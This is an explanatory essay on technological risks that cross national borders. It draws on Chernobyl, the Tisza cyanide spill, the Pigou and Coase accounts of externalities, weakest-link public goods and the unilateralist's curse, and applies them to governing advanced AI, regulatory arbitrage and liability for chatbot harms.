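# Why some technologies create risks that cross borders and need an international response

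## What it means for a technological risk to cross a border

A technological risk crosses a border when a technology in one country could harm people in another. Legal texts call such risks "transboundary". Most of the familiar cases concern the environment or food. *Global Change and Transboundary Risks* (Tait, Bruce and colleagues, 2003) lists the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, acid rain in Europe and North America, pollution of the Rhine and the Great Lakes, mad cow disease, genetically modified crops and climate change. Artificial intelligence is a more recent case. A company can train an AI system in one country, run it on computers in another and sell access to it nearly everywhere, so the people harmed by its failures may live under governments that had no say in how the company built it.

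In some ordinary cases, harm from a technology crosses a border but states do not need to deal with it together. Explaining why requires a few definitions.

### Hazard, harm, risk and uncertainty

A hazard is something that can cause harm, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. A pond of cyanide behind a dam is a hazard even if the dam never fails. Harm is damage to life, health, property, reputation or the natural environment that people depend on. Risk is the possibility of harm, described where the evidence allows by how likely and how severe the harm is.

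The word "risk" also has narrower meanings, and mixing them causes trouble. *The low-carbon risk society*, a study of climate policy, lists five that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and others have distinguished. Suppose a reactor has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people. "Risk" may mean the accident, the fault in the reactor that would cause it, or the probability of one in 10,000. It may also mean the statistical expectation, 1,000 deaths multiplied by 1/10,000, or 0.1 deaths a year. Decision theorists also use it for the situation of a regulator who knows such probabilities. None of these five meanings depends on where the 1,000 people live. If 900 of them live in a neighboring state, the expected loss is still 0.1 deaths a year, but 0.09 of it falls on people who cannot vote out the government that licensed the reactor.

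Often nobody has usable probabilities for a risk. This is called uncertainty, or sometimes "Knightian" uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, who separated it from measurable risk in 1921. A risk that no one can quantify is still a risk in the broad sense, but it is harder to compare, insure and argue about. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a study of legal liability for AI, describes the risks of AI as uncertain in this sense because both their probability and their severity are indeterminate. This description fits catastrophic failures, which have no record from which to estimate anything, much better than it fits some other AI risks. For example, Tran also reports that large insurers are piloting policies against losses from chatbots' false statements, and an insurer needs at least a rough idea of how often it will have to pay.

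### Where a border lies

A border here means the limit of a state's power to make and enforce rules. This limit mostly follows the line on the map, but the power to make rules extends further than the power to enforce them. For example, the European Union's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the Union, but European inspectors may not enter a data centre in California without American consent.

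A risk crosses a border when its source lies under one state's jurisdiction and its possible victims lie under another's. The risk researchers Jeanne and Roger Kasperson define it more fully in their chapter "Border Crossings". According to *Reaction paper* (Farr, 2005), a student's summary of the chapter, their definition covers anything people do, in one state or several, that threatens the health, welfare or surroundings of people in another, now or later. A threat is enough under this definition, so a risk can count as crossing a border for decades even if no harm reaches the other side.

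Under Tran's wider definition, an AI harm is cross-border if its causal chain runs through more than one state. Suppose an American is harmed by following bad advice from an American company's chatbot, which runs on a computer in Ireland. This harm would count as cross-border, even though the US government has power over both the company and the person harmed. The narrower definition rightly excludes this case, because cross-border risk becomes a problem only when the people in danger and the people who could remove the danger answer to different authorities.

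### Five routes

Things of very different kinds can cross, and what a threatened state can do by itself depends a good deal on which.

The oldest way for a technological risk to cross a border is through its physical effects. In January 2000 cyanide escaped from a waste store at a partly Australian-owned gold mine in Romania and poisoned the Tisza and the Danube. Hungary could not stop the polluted water from flowing in. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on managing cross-border risks in Europe, Linnerooth-Bayer expected fishermen and other victims in Hungary and further downstream to bear most of the losses, and the mine's owners and their governments to bear few.

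Products and services cross borders because somebody sells them. In 1988 Britain banned farmers from giving their cattle meat and bone meal, the feed that spread mad cow disease, but it went on exporting the feed. In these cases the receiving country can inspect shipments or refuse them.

Knowledge that can be copied can cross borders without passing through any checkpoint. In May 2013 a group in Texas published the design files for a plastic gun that anyone with a 3D printer could make. The US State Department had the files taken down within days, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. An open-weight AI model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, spreads in the same way, and the copies remain even if the developer removes the original.

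A design file does nothing until somebody uses it, but people and software can cross a border and act there. In June 2017 attackers hid a destructive program, later named NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread by itself between networks and disabled computers at many organizations, including the Danish shipping company Maersk, where nobody had chosen to run it.

Competitive pressure differs from the other routes because no object crosses the border. Tait and colleagues write that industry often regards the control of such risks as a brake on competitiveness and innovation, citing among other works a 1993 House of Lords inquiry into British biotechnology regulation. If one country regulates its laboratories loosely, firms elsewhere can tell their own governments that strict rules will drive the work abroad. A government that gives way then has a more dangerous laboratory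 at home. Whether this is a cross-border risk is debatable, because the hazard is domestic and only the reason for tolerating it came from outside. It still belongs with the other routes, because a state that looked only for poisons, goods and programs arriving from abroad would miss it.

### The Kaspersons' four types

The Kaspersons also sorted cross-border risks into four types, by where they start and how far they reach. Russell (2005) gives examples of each type in *Reaction Paper #5*, another student summary from the same course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

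Border-impact risks affect areas close to a border, as when a town pollutes the water of a downstream town in the neighbouring country. The Swedish nuclear power station at Barsebäck is an example. It stood opposite Copenhagen on the narrow strait between Sweden and Denmark, and *To trust or not to trust?* (Meyer, 2022) recounts how it strained relations between the two countries until it closed in stages, in 1999 and 2005. Farr lists reasons why border regions attract dangerous plants: part of the risk falls on another country, the rules may be laxer, and national governments give these regions little attention.

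Point-source risks have one identifiable origin and distant effects. Russell's examples are the Tisza spill and Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Chernobyl accident began early on Saturday 26 April 1986, but the world did not learn of it until Monday 28 April. That morning, monitors at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden, some 1,100 kilometres away, detected radioactivity on a worker's shoes. The staff first suspected a leak at their own plant, but measurements elsewhere in Scandinavia and the wind direction soon pointed to the Soviet Union, which admitted the accident that evening. *The Chernobyl Accident*, Malone's legal study of the case, notes that the world did not learn the exact sequence of events for months.

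Over the following days, changing winds carried the fallout across much of Europe, and rain brought it down in patches. Some British hill farmers could not sell their sheep freely until 2012. The heaviest contamination fell on what are now Belarus, Ukraine and Russia, so the state that controlled the reactor also suffered most from the accident. It failed to run the station safely even though doing so was strongly in its own interest.

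Structural or policy risks come from how a country arranges its economy rather than from a single plant or accident. Russell's example is the American preference for transport by car, which affects other states through, for instance, demand for oil. The Kaspersons' last type, global environmental risks, covers changes to systems that everyone shares, such as a warming climate.

According to Jaramillo's course summary, *Transboundary risks*, border-impact and point-source risks both have a fairly precise source but differ in reach. The sources of structural and global risks are hard to pin down, and their effects tend to be diffuse. This matters in practice because a government can direct a complaint about a reactor to whoever is responsible for it, which is harder to do when the source is unclear.

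The types in this scheme overlap. A modest leak at Barsebäck would have been a border-impact risk, while a meltdown would have been a point-source risk on the scale of a continent, so the scheme classifies possible accidents better than it classifies installations. It also fits copyable knowledge poorly. An open-weight model has a precise source on the day a company releases its files on the internet, but a year later there may be thousands of copies, some of them altered, held by people unknown to the company. The Kaspersons were writing about hazards that weaken as they spread, as fallout does, whereas a copied file is as potent as the original.

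### The mayor and the chatbot

Tran describes a much smaller case. An Australian regional mayor considered suing OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, for defamation because the chatbot had produced text that falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead.

This harm crossed a border by any of the definitions above. The company operated under American law, the mayor and his voters lived under Australian law, and a service carried the false statement from one country to the other. Tran raises the legal questions of who is responsible for words that a machine composed, which country's courts may hear the case, and whose law they should apply.

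Only the puzzle about the machine is new; courts have faced the other two before. In *Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002), the High Court of Australia allowed a Melbourne businessman to sue an American publisher in his home state over an article on its website, reasoning that defamation happens where people read the words. An Australian judge might well treat a chatbot's answer the same way, though nobody can be sure without a trial. Collecting damages could be harder, because the SPEECH Act, an American statute of 2010, restricts the enforcement in the United States of foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American protections for speech. Even a mayor who won might therefore have had to rely on whatever the company owned or earned in Australia.

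Still, Australia and the United States would not have needed a new agreement. The mayor knew what had happened to him, a court could have set damages, and whether the remedy worked would not have depended on what France or Japan did about chatbots. If the same system defamed a mayor in each of fifty countries, each country's courts could decide their own case independently.

### Crossing a border and needing coordination

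A technological risk crosses a border when a hazard in one state can harm people in another. Whether it also needs coordination depends on the remedies and on what each state can achieve alone. Coordination here means that states adjust their conduct to one another through a shared rule, agreement or institution. It can involve just two governments and no world authority. For example, Russell and Farr both report that Sweden, worried about the Ignalina nuclear power station in Lithuania, spent its own taxpayers' money on making the station safer.

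Writers on the subject do not always distinguish risks that cross borders from risks that need an international response. *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*, a research agenda, observes that impacts across jurisdictions complicate accountability, planning and coordination. They did complicate matters for the mayor, but a national court may be able to handle such complications. Tran's case for going beyond national responses is strongest when it concerns what states can do alone, because some catastrophes would exceed what any single state could regulate, repair or compensate. Neither the fact that a harm crosses a border nor its size would be enough to make that case. Size matters to lawyers for a different reason, which is that states have a duty to prevent harm abroad only when the harm is "significant".

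A single risk can require international cooperation for some remedies but not for others. The Soviet Union could have built and run a safer reactor without help, and Sweden could measure the fallout by itself. But no Swedish law could oblige the Soviet Union to give warning, so in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. A country can also keep out a foreign product it distrusts by acting alone, but the exporting country may object. When the European Community banned hormone-treated beef, the United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization and won in 1998. States may therefore need shared rules about when each of them is free to act alone.

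A risk's route across a border is therefore little help in deciding when states must act together and when each can protect itself. That decision also requires knowing who has reason to prevent the harm when most of the victims are foreigners, and who is responsible afterwards if a dozen firms in as many countries contributed to it.

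## Externalities between countries

A government that licenses a mine, a reactor or an AI laboratory has much less reason to weigh the danger to foreigners than the danger to its own voters. Economists call such neglected danger an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who have no part in the decision and that the decision-maker does not count.

### Pigou's tax

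The classic account of externalities is in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920 by the British economist A. C. Pigou, though he did not use the word. He described cases where one person, while serving a paying customer, also helps or harms somebody else, and nobody can collect payment for the help or enforce compensation for the harm. One of his examples was factory smoke, which damages a town's buildings and vegetables and makes residents spend more on laundry and lighting. None of these costs appear in the factory's accounts.

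Pigou's remedy was a tax. Suppose each tonne of output earns the factory's owner $50 and does $70 of damage to the town. The owner keeps producing, although owner and town together lose $20 on every tonne. If the government taxes the smoke at $70 per tonne of output, the owner will stop, or will fit a filter if a filter costs less than $50 per tonne. The tax equals the harm from one more tonne, so an owner who looks only at profit now decides as if the town's losses were his own. Pigou proposed subsidies for activities that help outsiders.

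He mostly left out effects on other countries, because he wanted to maximize the "national dividend", roughly what we now call national income. When he considered an English loan that allows a foreign government to fight a war, he subtracted from the lenders' interest the loss that the English would suffer from a poorer world. He counted the ruin of the countries at war only so far as it made England poorer. A self-interested government counts harm abroad in much the same way.

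### Coase's bargain

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected that economists who followed Pigou had misdescribed the choice that externalities present. In one of his cases, a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door. Stopping the machinery would spare the doctor but harm the confectioner. Because the harm is reciprocal, Coase thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

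He also argued that the two neighbours might settle the matter without a tax. Suppose a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the law makes the rancher liable, the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without the steer, and he gives up that money if he keeps it. The steer costs him $3 under either rule, so he keeps it only if it earns more than that, and the herd is the same size whichever of them the law makes pay.

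This works only if both sides already know who holds the right and bargaining costs almost nothing. Coase himself called the second assumption very unrealistic, because people have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps it. Where smoke affects a vast number of people, he thought government regulation might well do better than private bargains, though he warned that regulation has costs too and that doing nothing is sometimes cheapest. Both men therefore relied on a government, Pigou to levy the tax and Coase to define the rights and enforce the contracts.

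### What is missing at a border

No government has authority over countries in the way a national government has authority over a factory and a town. Hungary could not tax the Romanian mine that poisoned the Tisza, and Romania could but had less reason to. A threatened country can tax a dangerous product when it arrives at a port, but it cannot do the same with polluted water or a copied file. A country that taxes hazardous activities within its own borders may also drive them abroad. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) broadly favour such taxes but warn that a levy on data centres' electricity or water could prompt companies to move their computing to the cheapest jurisdiction abroad.

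Bargaining carries over somewhat better to dealings between countries. Sweden's spending on the Ignalina nuclear station in Lithuania was close to what Coase had in mind, because the danger came from one known plant and two governments could discuss it. The potential victim paid, which Coase's reasoning allows, since he set aside questions of equity. But a state that is paid to remove one danger has a reason to keep another to bargain with later. Coase noticed that a rancher might enlarge his herd to extract a bigger payment, and he regarded this as mere manoeuvring before a deal. Such manoeuvring is harder to dismiss between countries, because no court can hold them to the deal afterwards.

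Bargaining would be harder over advanced AI than over Ignalina. States have not agreed whether one country may release an open-weight model that others consider dangerous, so each side would start by claiming that the other should pay. There are nearly 200 states, and many of the victims could not take part through any of them. Nobody knows in advance whose hospital a criminal will attack with the help of an AI system, and some victims are not yet born. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that future generations cannot penalize a company today, so companies will probably invest too little in protecting them.

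### A worked example

Simple arithmetic can show how far a state's interest falls short of the world's. Suppose a precaution would cost a country c and lower the probability of a disaster by d. The disaster would cost H worldwide, and a share s of that would fall at home. Then:

- a self-interested state acts alone if s × d × H > c;
- the world gains if d × H > c.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a disaster would cause $10 trillion of harm worldwide (H), with 20% of it falling on one state (s). That state could take a precaution that costs $4 billion (c) and lowers the probability of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points (d). The precaution would prevent an expected $10 billion of harm worldwide, but only $2 billion of it at home. If the state counts only harm at home, it will not spend the $4 billion, and the world will lose a net benefit of $6 billion.

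| Share of the harm at home | Expected benefit at home | Does the state pay $4 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 billion | No |
| 20% | $2 billion | No |
| 40% | $4 billion | It breaks even |
| 60% | $6 billion | Yes |

With these numbers, a state acts alone only if it would bear more than 40% of the losses. Few countries are large enough for that in a worldwide disaster, but cost matters as much as size. If the precaution cost $1 billion, the country with a 20% share would take it without a treaty. It would neglect precautions that cost between $2 billion and $10 billion, which is more than it would save by itself but less than all countries would save together.

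Coase's bargain could close this gap in principle. The country is $2 billion short and the rest of the world would gain $8 billion, so any payment between those two sums would leave both sides better off. But if the rest of the world were 100 countries gaining $80 million each, each would prefer the others to pay, which is the free-rider problem common to public goods.

Nobody can estimate d or H for AI with any confidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies' safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds found in aviation and nuclear power. The inequality can explain why a state would protect foreigners too little, but a regulator cannot use it to decide how much to spend.

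It also suggests that countries with large AI industries, which would pay most of c in lost business, should be more reluctant to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) offers some support. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted bills with mandatory duties, while places with more developed AI industries tend to prefer voluntary rules. But South Korea, which has a substantial AI industry, has passed a framework act with binding requirements, and the mapping does not establish whether industry and regulation are related. Draft bills are also weaker evidence than laws in force, because a strict bill is easier to draft than to pass and enforce.

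### Regulatory arbitrage

So far the example assumes that the dangerous activity stays where it is. But it may move to a country with laxer rules, often while still serving customers in the stricter country, which is called regulatory arbitrage. If half the activity left in response to the precaution, d might fall by half, and the home country's benefit would shrink from $2 billion to $1 billion, so a government that expects this has even less reason to act.

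In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala warns of a race to the bottom, in which developers who find safety audits burdensome take their work elsewhere. He offers no data on how often they do. In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold write that a company facing a new rule can comply, leave the market or evade the rule. Evasion costs companies little when their products are digital. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on fair use, and showed snippets to Europeans without incurring European copyright liability for the scanning. Yet the paper finds that evasion is relatively rare, partly because companies know that governments can extend the reach of their laws, as the EU did with its AI Act.

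Evidence on AI models suggests that companies respond to regulation more by withholding products than by relocating. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the research organization GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Regulation, mainly data protection law, seems to have been the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but regulators could not yet enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models during that period. Withholding a model protects Europeans from faults that would harm them as users, but it does not protect a European hospital from an attacker who uses the model in a country where it is on sale.

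Moving a leading laboratory would be much harder than withholding a product. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the American president could block a departure with export controls on chips and emergency powers over financial transactions. A company that left anyway would lose most of its computing power and its access to American banks. This forecast depends partly on the president's willingness to use these powers, but the powers exist. The destination matters too, because its government may also restrict AI products. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes OpenAI's warnings about regulatory arbitrage, noting that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while they assessed its security.

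Some governments advertise laxer rules. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised technology companies that AI would stay "unregulated" there, as the Buenos Aires Times reported in *Milei promises tech firms new laws and 'unregulated' AI in Argentina* (2026). Lancieri and his co-authors have Ireland in mind as a precedent. It attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, gained jobs and exports, and left other EU countries with much of the harm. Governments can also be lax unintentionally. Tran observes that they differ widely in their ability to audit AI systems, so a strict law may have little effect where nobody can check compliance.

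A company can place a data centre abroad more easily than it can move its whole business. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* covers 247 projects announced between 2018 and 2025, and estimates that each extra 100 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour on a country's grid raised the country's probability of attracting new capacity by 8.1 percentage points. Companies may have chosen these countries for their looser rules, or because carbon-heavy grids had cheap or spare electricity.

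For the most advanced AI, companies' threats to move probably matter more than actual moves. Lancieri and his co-authors report that American technology companies used the innovation race to press California's governor to veto an AI safety bill in 2024. If Redwood Research is right, legislators in Washington could safely ignore such threats. But a country that already hosts the leading laboratories and regulates them lightly exposes foreigners to their risks even if no company moves to escape stricter rules.

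### What a company can pay

Domestic courts can also make a company take account of the harm it does, by holding it liable afterwards. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion disaster, a company with $500 billion in assets would bear only 5% of the loss, even if courts everywhere could make it pay out everything it owned. A precaution that lowered the probability of the disaster by one in 1,000 would save the company an expected $0.5 billion, so it would not spend $4 billion on that precaution. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it would arise even without borders.

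Argentina has been debating a government bill that would allow companies run by AI systems. Experts quoted in ABC Color's report on the bill (2026) called the plan a laboratory of artificial impunity. In Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), a reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Milei argues that if such companies are riskier than ordinary ones, it is more important that each has identifiable assets for its victims to claim. He is right that some assets are better than none, but they may still be too small to cover the harm, because a founder who expects trouble can put very little into the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that the bill requires a human promoter with unlimited liability, but a promoter can also lose only what he or she owns.

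A government can increase the money available to compensate victims by requiring insurance, but insurers can only pay up to a limit. The largest losses exceed that limit, so victims are not fully compensated unless someone else pays. This is one reason states have set up compensation schemes for nuclear accidents.

### Where the concept runs out

Benefits also cross borders, so a state that ignores foreigners can be too cautious as well as too careless. Pigou thought scientific research was the most important example of an activity that helps people who never pay for it, and a discovery made in one country can cure patients in all the others. A precaution that delays such benefits also harms foreigners. Suppose the $4 billion precaution deprived other countries of $7 billion in useful technology. Its total cost would be $11 billion, more than the $10 billion of harm it prevents. A country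 with a 60% share of the harm would adopt it anyway, because its own $6 billion benefit would exceed the $4 billion cost and it would ignore the $7 billion lost abroad.

It is also unclear which losses should count. An American AI service might take most of the work of translators in Portugal, and Faivre and Cen discuss displaced labour among the externalities of AI. Pigou rejected a similar argument about new machines. He argued that customers gain what the old producers lose through lower prices. His reply is weaker when the customers and the translators live in different countries, but it still shows that a loss to outsiders does not by itself prove that an activity makes the world worse off.

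*Externalities as a basis for regulation* (2016), a philosophical study, attributes the difficulty to the utilitarian basis of the economic analysis, which leaves no place for values such as freedom and justice. It compares externalities with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. The study argues that both need a theory of people's basic interests to distinguish a harm from a mere disadvantage. On this view, a poisoned river and a lost customer differ in kind, even if the damage is equal. Faivre and Cen make a related concession that privacy loss and discrimination may be poor candidates for taxation. A tax lets a company continue an activity as long as it pays, which is the wrong response if nobody should be doing it at all.

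Measuring harm in money can also distort the size of H. In the mid-1990s, economists writing for the UN's climate panel valued a death in a rich country at roughly fifteen times a death in a poor one, because they based the figures on what people could afford to pay for safety. Delegates from developing countries objected. Under that method, moving a dangerous plant from a rich country to a poor one reduces the expected loss even if it endangers just as many people.

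Finally, a state may neglect a danger to its own citizens. The Soviet Union suffered most from Chernobyl, so externalities were not the main reason it failed to run the reactor safely. Governments misjudge probabilities, give in to industries they should supervise, or put prestige ahead of safety. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that the geopolitical benefits of AI may make states reluctant to regulate it adequately. Persuading a government to count foreign losses would help little if it already disregards losses at home.

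Competition can also lead a government to neglect a danger it has judged correctly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). In the model, a disaster would strike all the racers alike. Each racer counts its own losses in full but may still cut safety to move faster if it expects the others to do so.

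## How the safety of all depends on what each country does

A country can remove every danger on its own territory and still suffer a disaster that starts abroad. Its safety also depends on what other countries do and how their efforts combine. Sometimes each country's precautions add to everyone's safety. In other cases, one careless country can undo the work of the rest, or one capable country can protect them all.

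### Safety as a public good

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from using it and one person's use does not leave less for others. The ozone layer is a standard example, because it protects even people in countries that went on producing the chemicals that damage it. This makes it tempting to free ride, or benefit from a public good while leaving others to pay for it.

Safety from a worldwide disaster often fits the definition. *For the Good of the Globe*, a study of why states should reduce catastrophic biological risks, points out that every country benefits when a pandemic is prevented, and that one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Protection during a pandemic can be different, because stockpiles of antibiotics or masks run out. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies the idea to society's ability to withstand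 failures of AI systems. Everyone shares the benefit, but the burden falls on those who slow development, limit what they release or pay for emergency capacity that may go unused. Mengesha therefore expects that there will be too little of this preparation.

The concept of a global public good is easy to apply too broadly. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett applied it to relations between states and counted the protection of human rights as a global public good because people everywhere sympathize with the victims. In a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) objects that if the harm lies in knowing about a massacre, a cover-up would supply the same good, perhaps more cheaply. The concept works best for outcomes that nearly everyone already wants, such as not dying in a pandemic. Rules on what chatbots may say about religion fit it poorly, because some countries regard such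 rules as protection and others as censorship.

### Four ways in which efforts combine

Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good was the sum of what each person contributed. Hirshleifer (1983) showed in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that it could also be the smallest contribution or the largest. Suppose three countries put in 2, 5 and 8 units of effort. They get 15 units of safety if their efforts add up, 2 if safety depends on the smallest effort, and 8 if it depends on the largest. An extra unit from the first country would increase safety in the first two cases but not in the third.

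Greenhouse gas emissions are close to a pure case of total effort. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so the effect on the climate depends on the total, and Monaco's refusal to cut its emissions would hardly change it. Free riding is severe in such cases. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models people who jointly keep a computer system running, each at a constant cost per unit of effort. The person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. If more people with the same costs and benefits join, total effort stays the same, although the ideal amount rises because more people depend on the system.

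Such problems call for an agreement that shares out the cost and makes it expensive to stay outside. Countries can punish a free rider by refusing to trade with it, whereas polluting more in retaliation would harm everybody. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, used trade restrictions, and once enough countries had joined, staying out cost more than complying. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gases for only 38 of the richest countries, so more than 150 others could free ride. Barrett gives these reasons for Montreal's success and Kyoto's failure. Anomaly adds that ozone-destroying chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not, so trade sanctions alone might not have saved Kyoto.

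Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with an imaginary island, Anarchia, where each citizen builds the dike on his own land and the sea comes in at the lowest point. Disease eradication works similarly. *Developing Eradication Investment Cases for Onchocerciasis, Lymphatic Filariasis, and Human African Trypanosomiasis* notes that the effort fails if a single country does not eliminate the disease at home. *The Corona-Pandemic* says that during an outbreak, one country that relaxes its controls too early endangers all the others.

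Suppose ten countries each keep a dangerous virus in a laboratory, and each has a 95% chance of containing it over the next decade. If their successes are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. With twenty countries, it is 36%. For all ten countries to have a 95% chance of succeeding, each would have to be about 99.5% reliable. But failures may not be independent. If all ten laboratories used the same make of air filter, for example, they would tend to fail together, and the chance that all succeed would be between 60% and 95%.

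By the same arithmetic, help does the most good in the least reliable country. If nine countries are 99% reliable and the tenth is only 50% reliable, all ten succeed about 46% of the time. Making the nine perfect would raise this to 50%, while bringing the tenth to 95% would raise it to 87%. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for safer laboratories in poor ones, much as Sweden paid for a safer reactor in Lithuania.

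Free riding is less tempting under the weakest-link rule, because a country that neglects its own part loses the benefit too. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found that players who moved one after another free rode least when the smallest contribution counted and most when the largest did. Mistrust is a bigger obstacle. Nobody on an island wants to build a high dike if a neighbour may build a low one, so all the dikes can stay low. In another experiment with a weakest-link game, most groups remained inefficient even when one member acted as leader. Varian suggests a legal standard of due care, under which anyone who falls short pays for the others' losses. The standard also gives everyone a level of effort to expect from the rest. States seldom face a court that could enforce such a standard, but inspections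 and published results can provide some of the same reassurance.

One successful mission is enough to deflect an asteroid. In 2022 the American space agency NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit, and any country may one day benefit from what NASA learned. A large country may find such a mission worth funding alone, but its leaders would still prefer another capable country to pay. States need to agree on who acts and who pays. They also need to consult each other beforehand, because a push that is too weak could move the point of impact from one country to another.

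Barrett also discusses mutual restraint, where states agree on what none of them will do. For example, atmospheric nuclear tests gave the testing country military knowledge but spread fallout over its neighbours. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop them in a 1963 treaty, but France and China did not join. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980. Many such cases resemble the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by breaking the agreement whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone breaks it than if everyone keeps it. Barrett (1999) explains that cooperation in this game collapses if the players meet only once and there is no authority above them. States that meet repeatedly can do better, provided they can detect violations. International time standards need much less policing, because a country that ignored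 them would mainly inconvenience itself.

### Flaws in shared software

A critical flaw in widely shared software combines two of these patterns. For example, a large share of the world's websites use the programming language PHP, so a single mistake in it can expose sites in every country.

Finding such a flaw depends on the single best effort. One audit that finds it is enough for every website in the world, and audits that miss it add nothing. Installing the fix is closer to a weakest-link problem, because each site has to do it and an attacker who takes over one site may be able to use it against others. It is not a pure weakest-link problem, since a small business's neglected website would not bring down the rest of the internet.

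Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. They can compare the old code with the new and then attack sites that have not yet installed the fix, so a site that is slow to update may be in more danger after the fix is published than before.

One rich government or company could pay for audits of shared software on its own, but it could not install the fixes on millions of foreign servers. Installing them depends on automatic updates, hosting companies, and keeping each flaw secret long enough for the fix to reach servers before attackers do.

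### The unilateralist's curse

When a technology lets one actor affect everyone, restraint can fail even if every actor wants what is best for the world. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes groups in which any member can act even if the others disagree. If all of them rely on their own judgement, the most optimistic member decides for the group. The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the prize.

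Suppose that a step would in fact do harm, and that each of n actors has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. One actor refrains with probability 1 − p. If their judgements are independent, all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one acts is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance that one actor misjudges | 5 actors | 20 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
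| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

The weakest-link calculation applies here too. If twenty actors decide independently and each refrains 95% of the time, all twenty will refrain 36% of the time, and at least one will act the other 64%. If all twenty relied on the same mistaken study, they would err together, and the chance that at least one acts would fall towards 5%.

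Bostrom and colleagues derive p from the size of people's errors. In their model, nobody is selfish or biased towards action. Each actor's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error, equally likely to be too high or too low. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each actor has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the step beneficial. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half.

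Many settlers in Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, but in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, expecting little harm and some good hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Obeying national law does not solve the problem when a technology's effects cross borders. It reduces the number of decision-makers, perhaps from thousands of scientists to fewer than 200 governments, but the government most in favour of a risky step can still permit it, and the effects can reach every other country.

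### Remedies, and their cost

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the actors first share their evidence and reasoning. This may settle the disagreement, though people often still disagree after reading the same evidence. Sharing evidence is also sometimes dangerous, as when scientists are debating whether to publish a method for making a virus more contagious.

Actors who cannot talk to one another can still correct for the unilateralist's curse by asking what it would imply if they were the only one in favour. In one version of the model, where the average step is neither good nor bad, a lone actor should go ahead whenever it estimates the step's value to be above zero. With two actors the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four to 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, stresses that the curse affects naive actors rather than those who know how fallible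 they are. But few governments could work out such a threshold, and each would have to guess how many others had the same choice.

The last remedy lets the actors keep their own opinions but changes who decides. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought." The actors might follow an existing institution or hold a majority vote. If five actors each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that a majority is wrong is about 0.1%, compared with a 23% chance that at least one is.

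It is less clear who should vote. Limiting the vote to those able to take the step excludes anyone who thought it dangerous and never acquired the means. Under that rule, most countries would have no say over advanced AI, including any that stayed out because they judged it too risky. Giving a vote to everyone able to act raises another problem, because a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result could still influence the others' votes.

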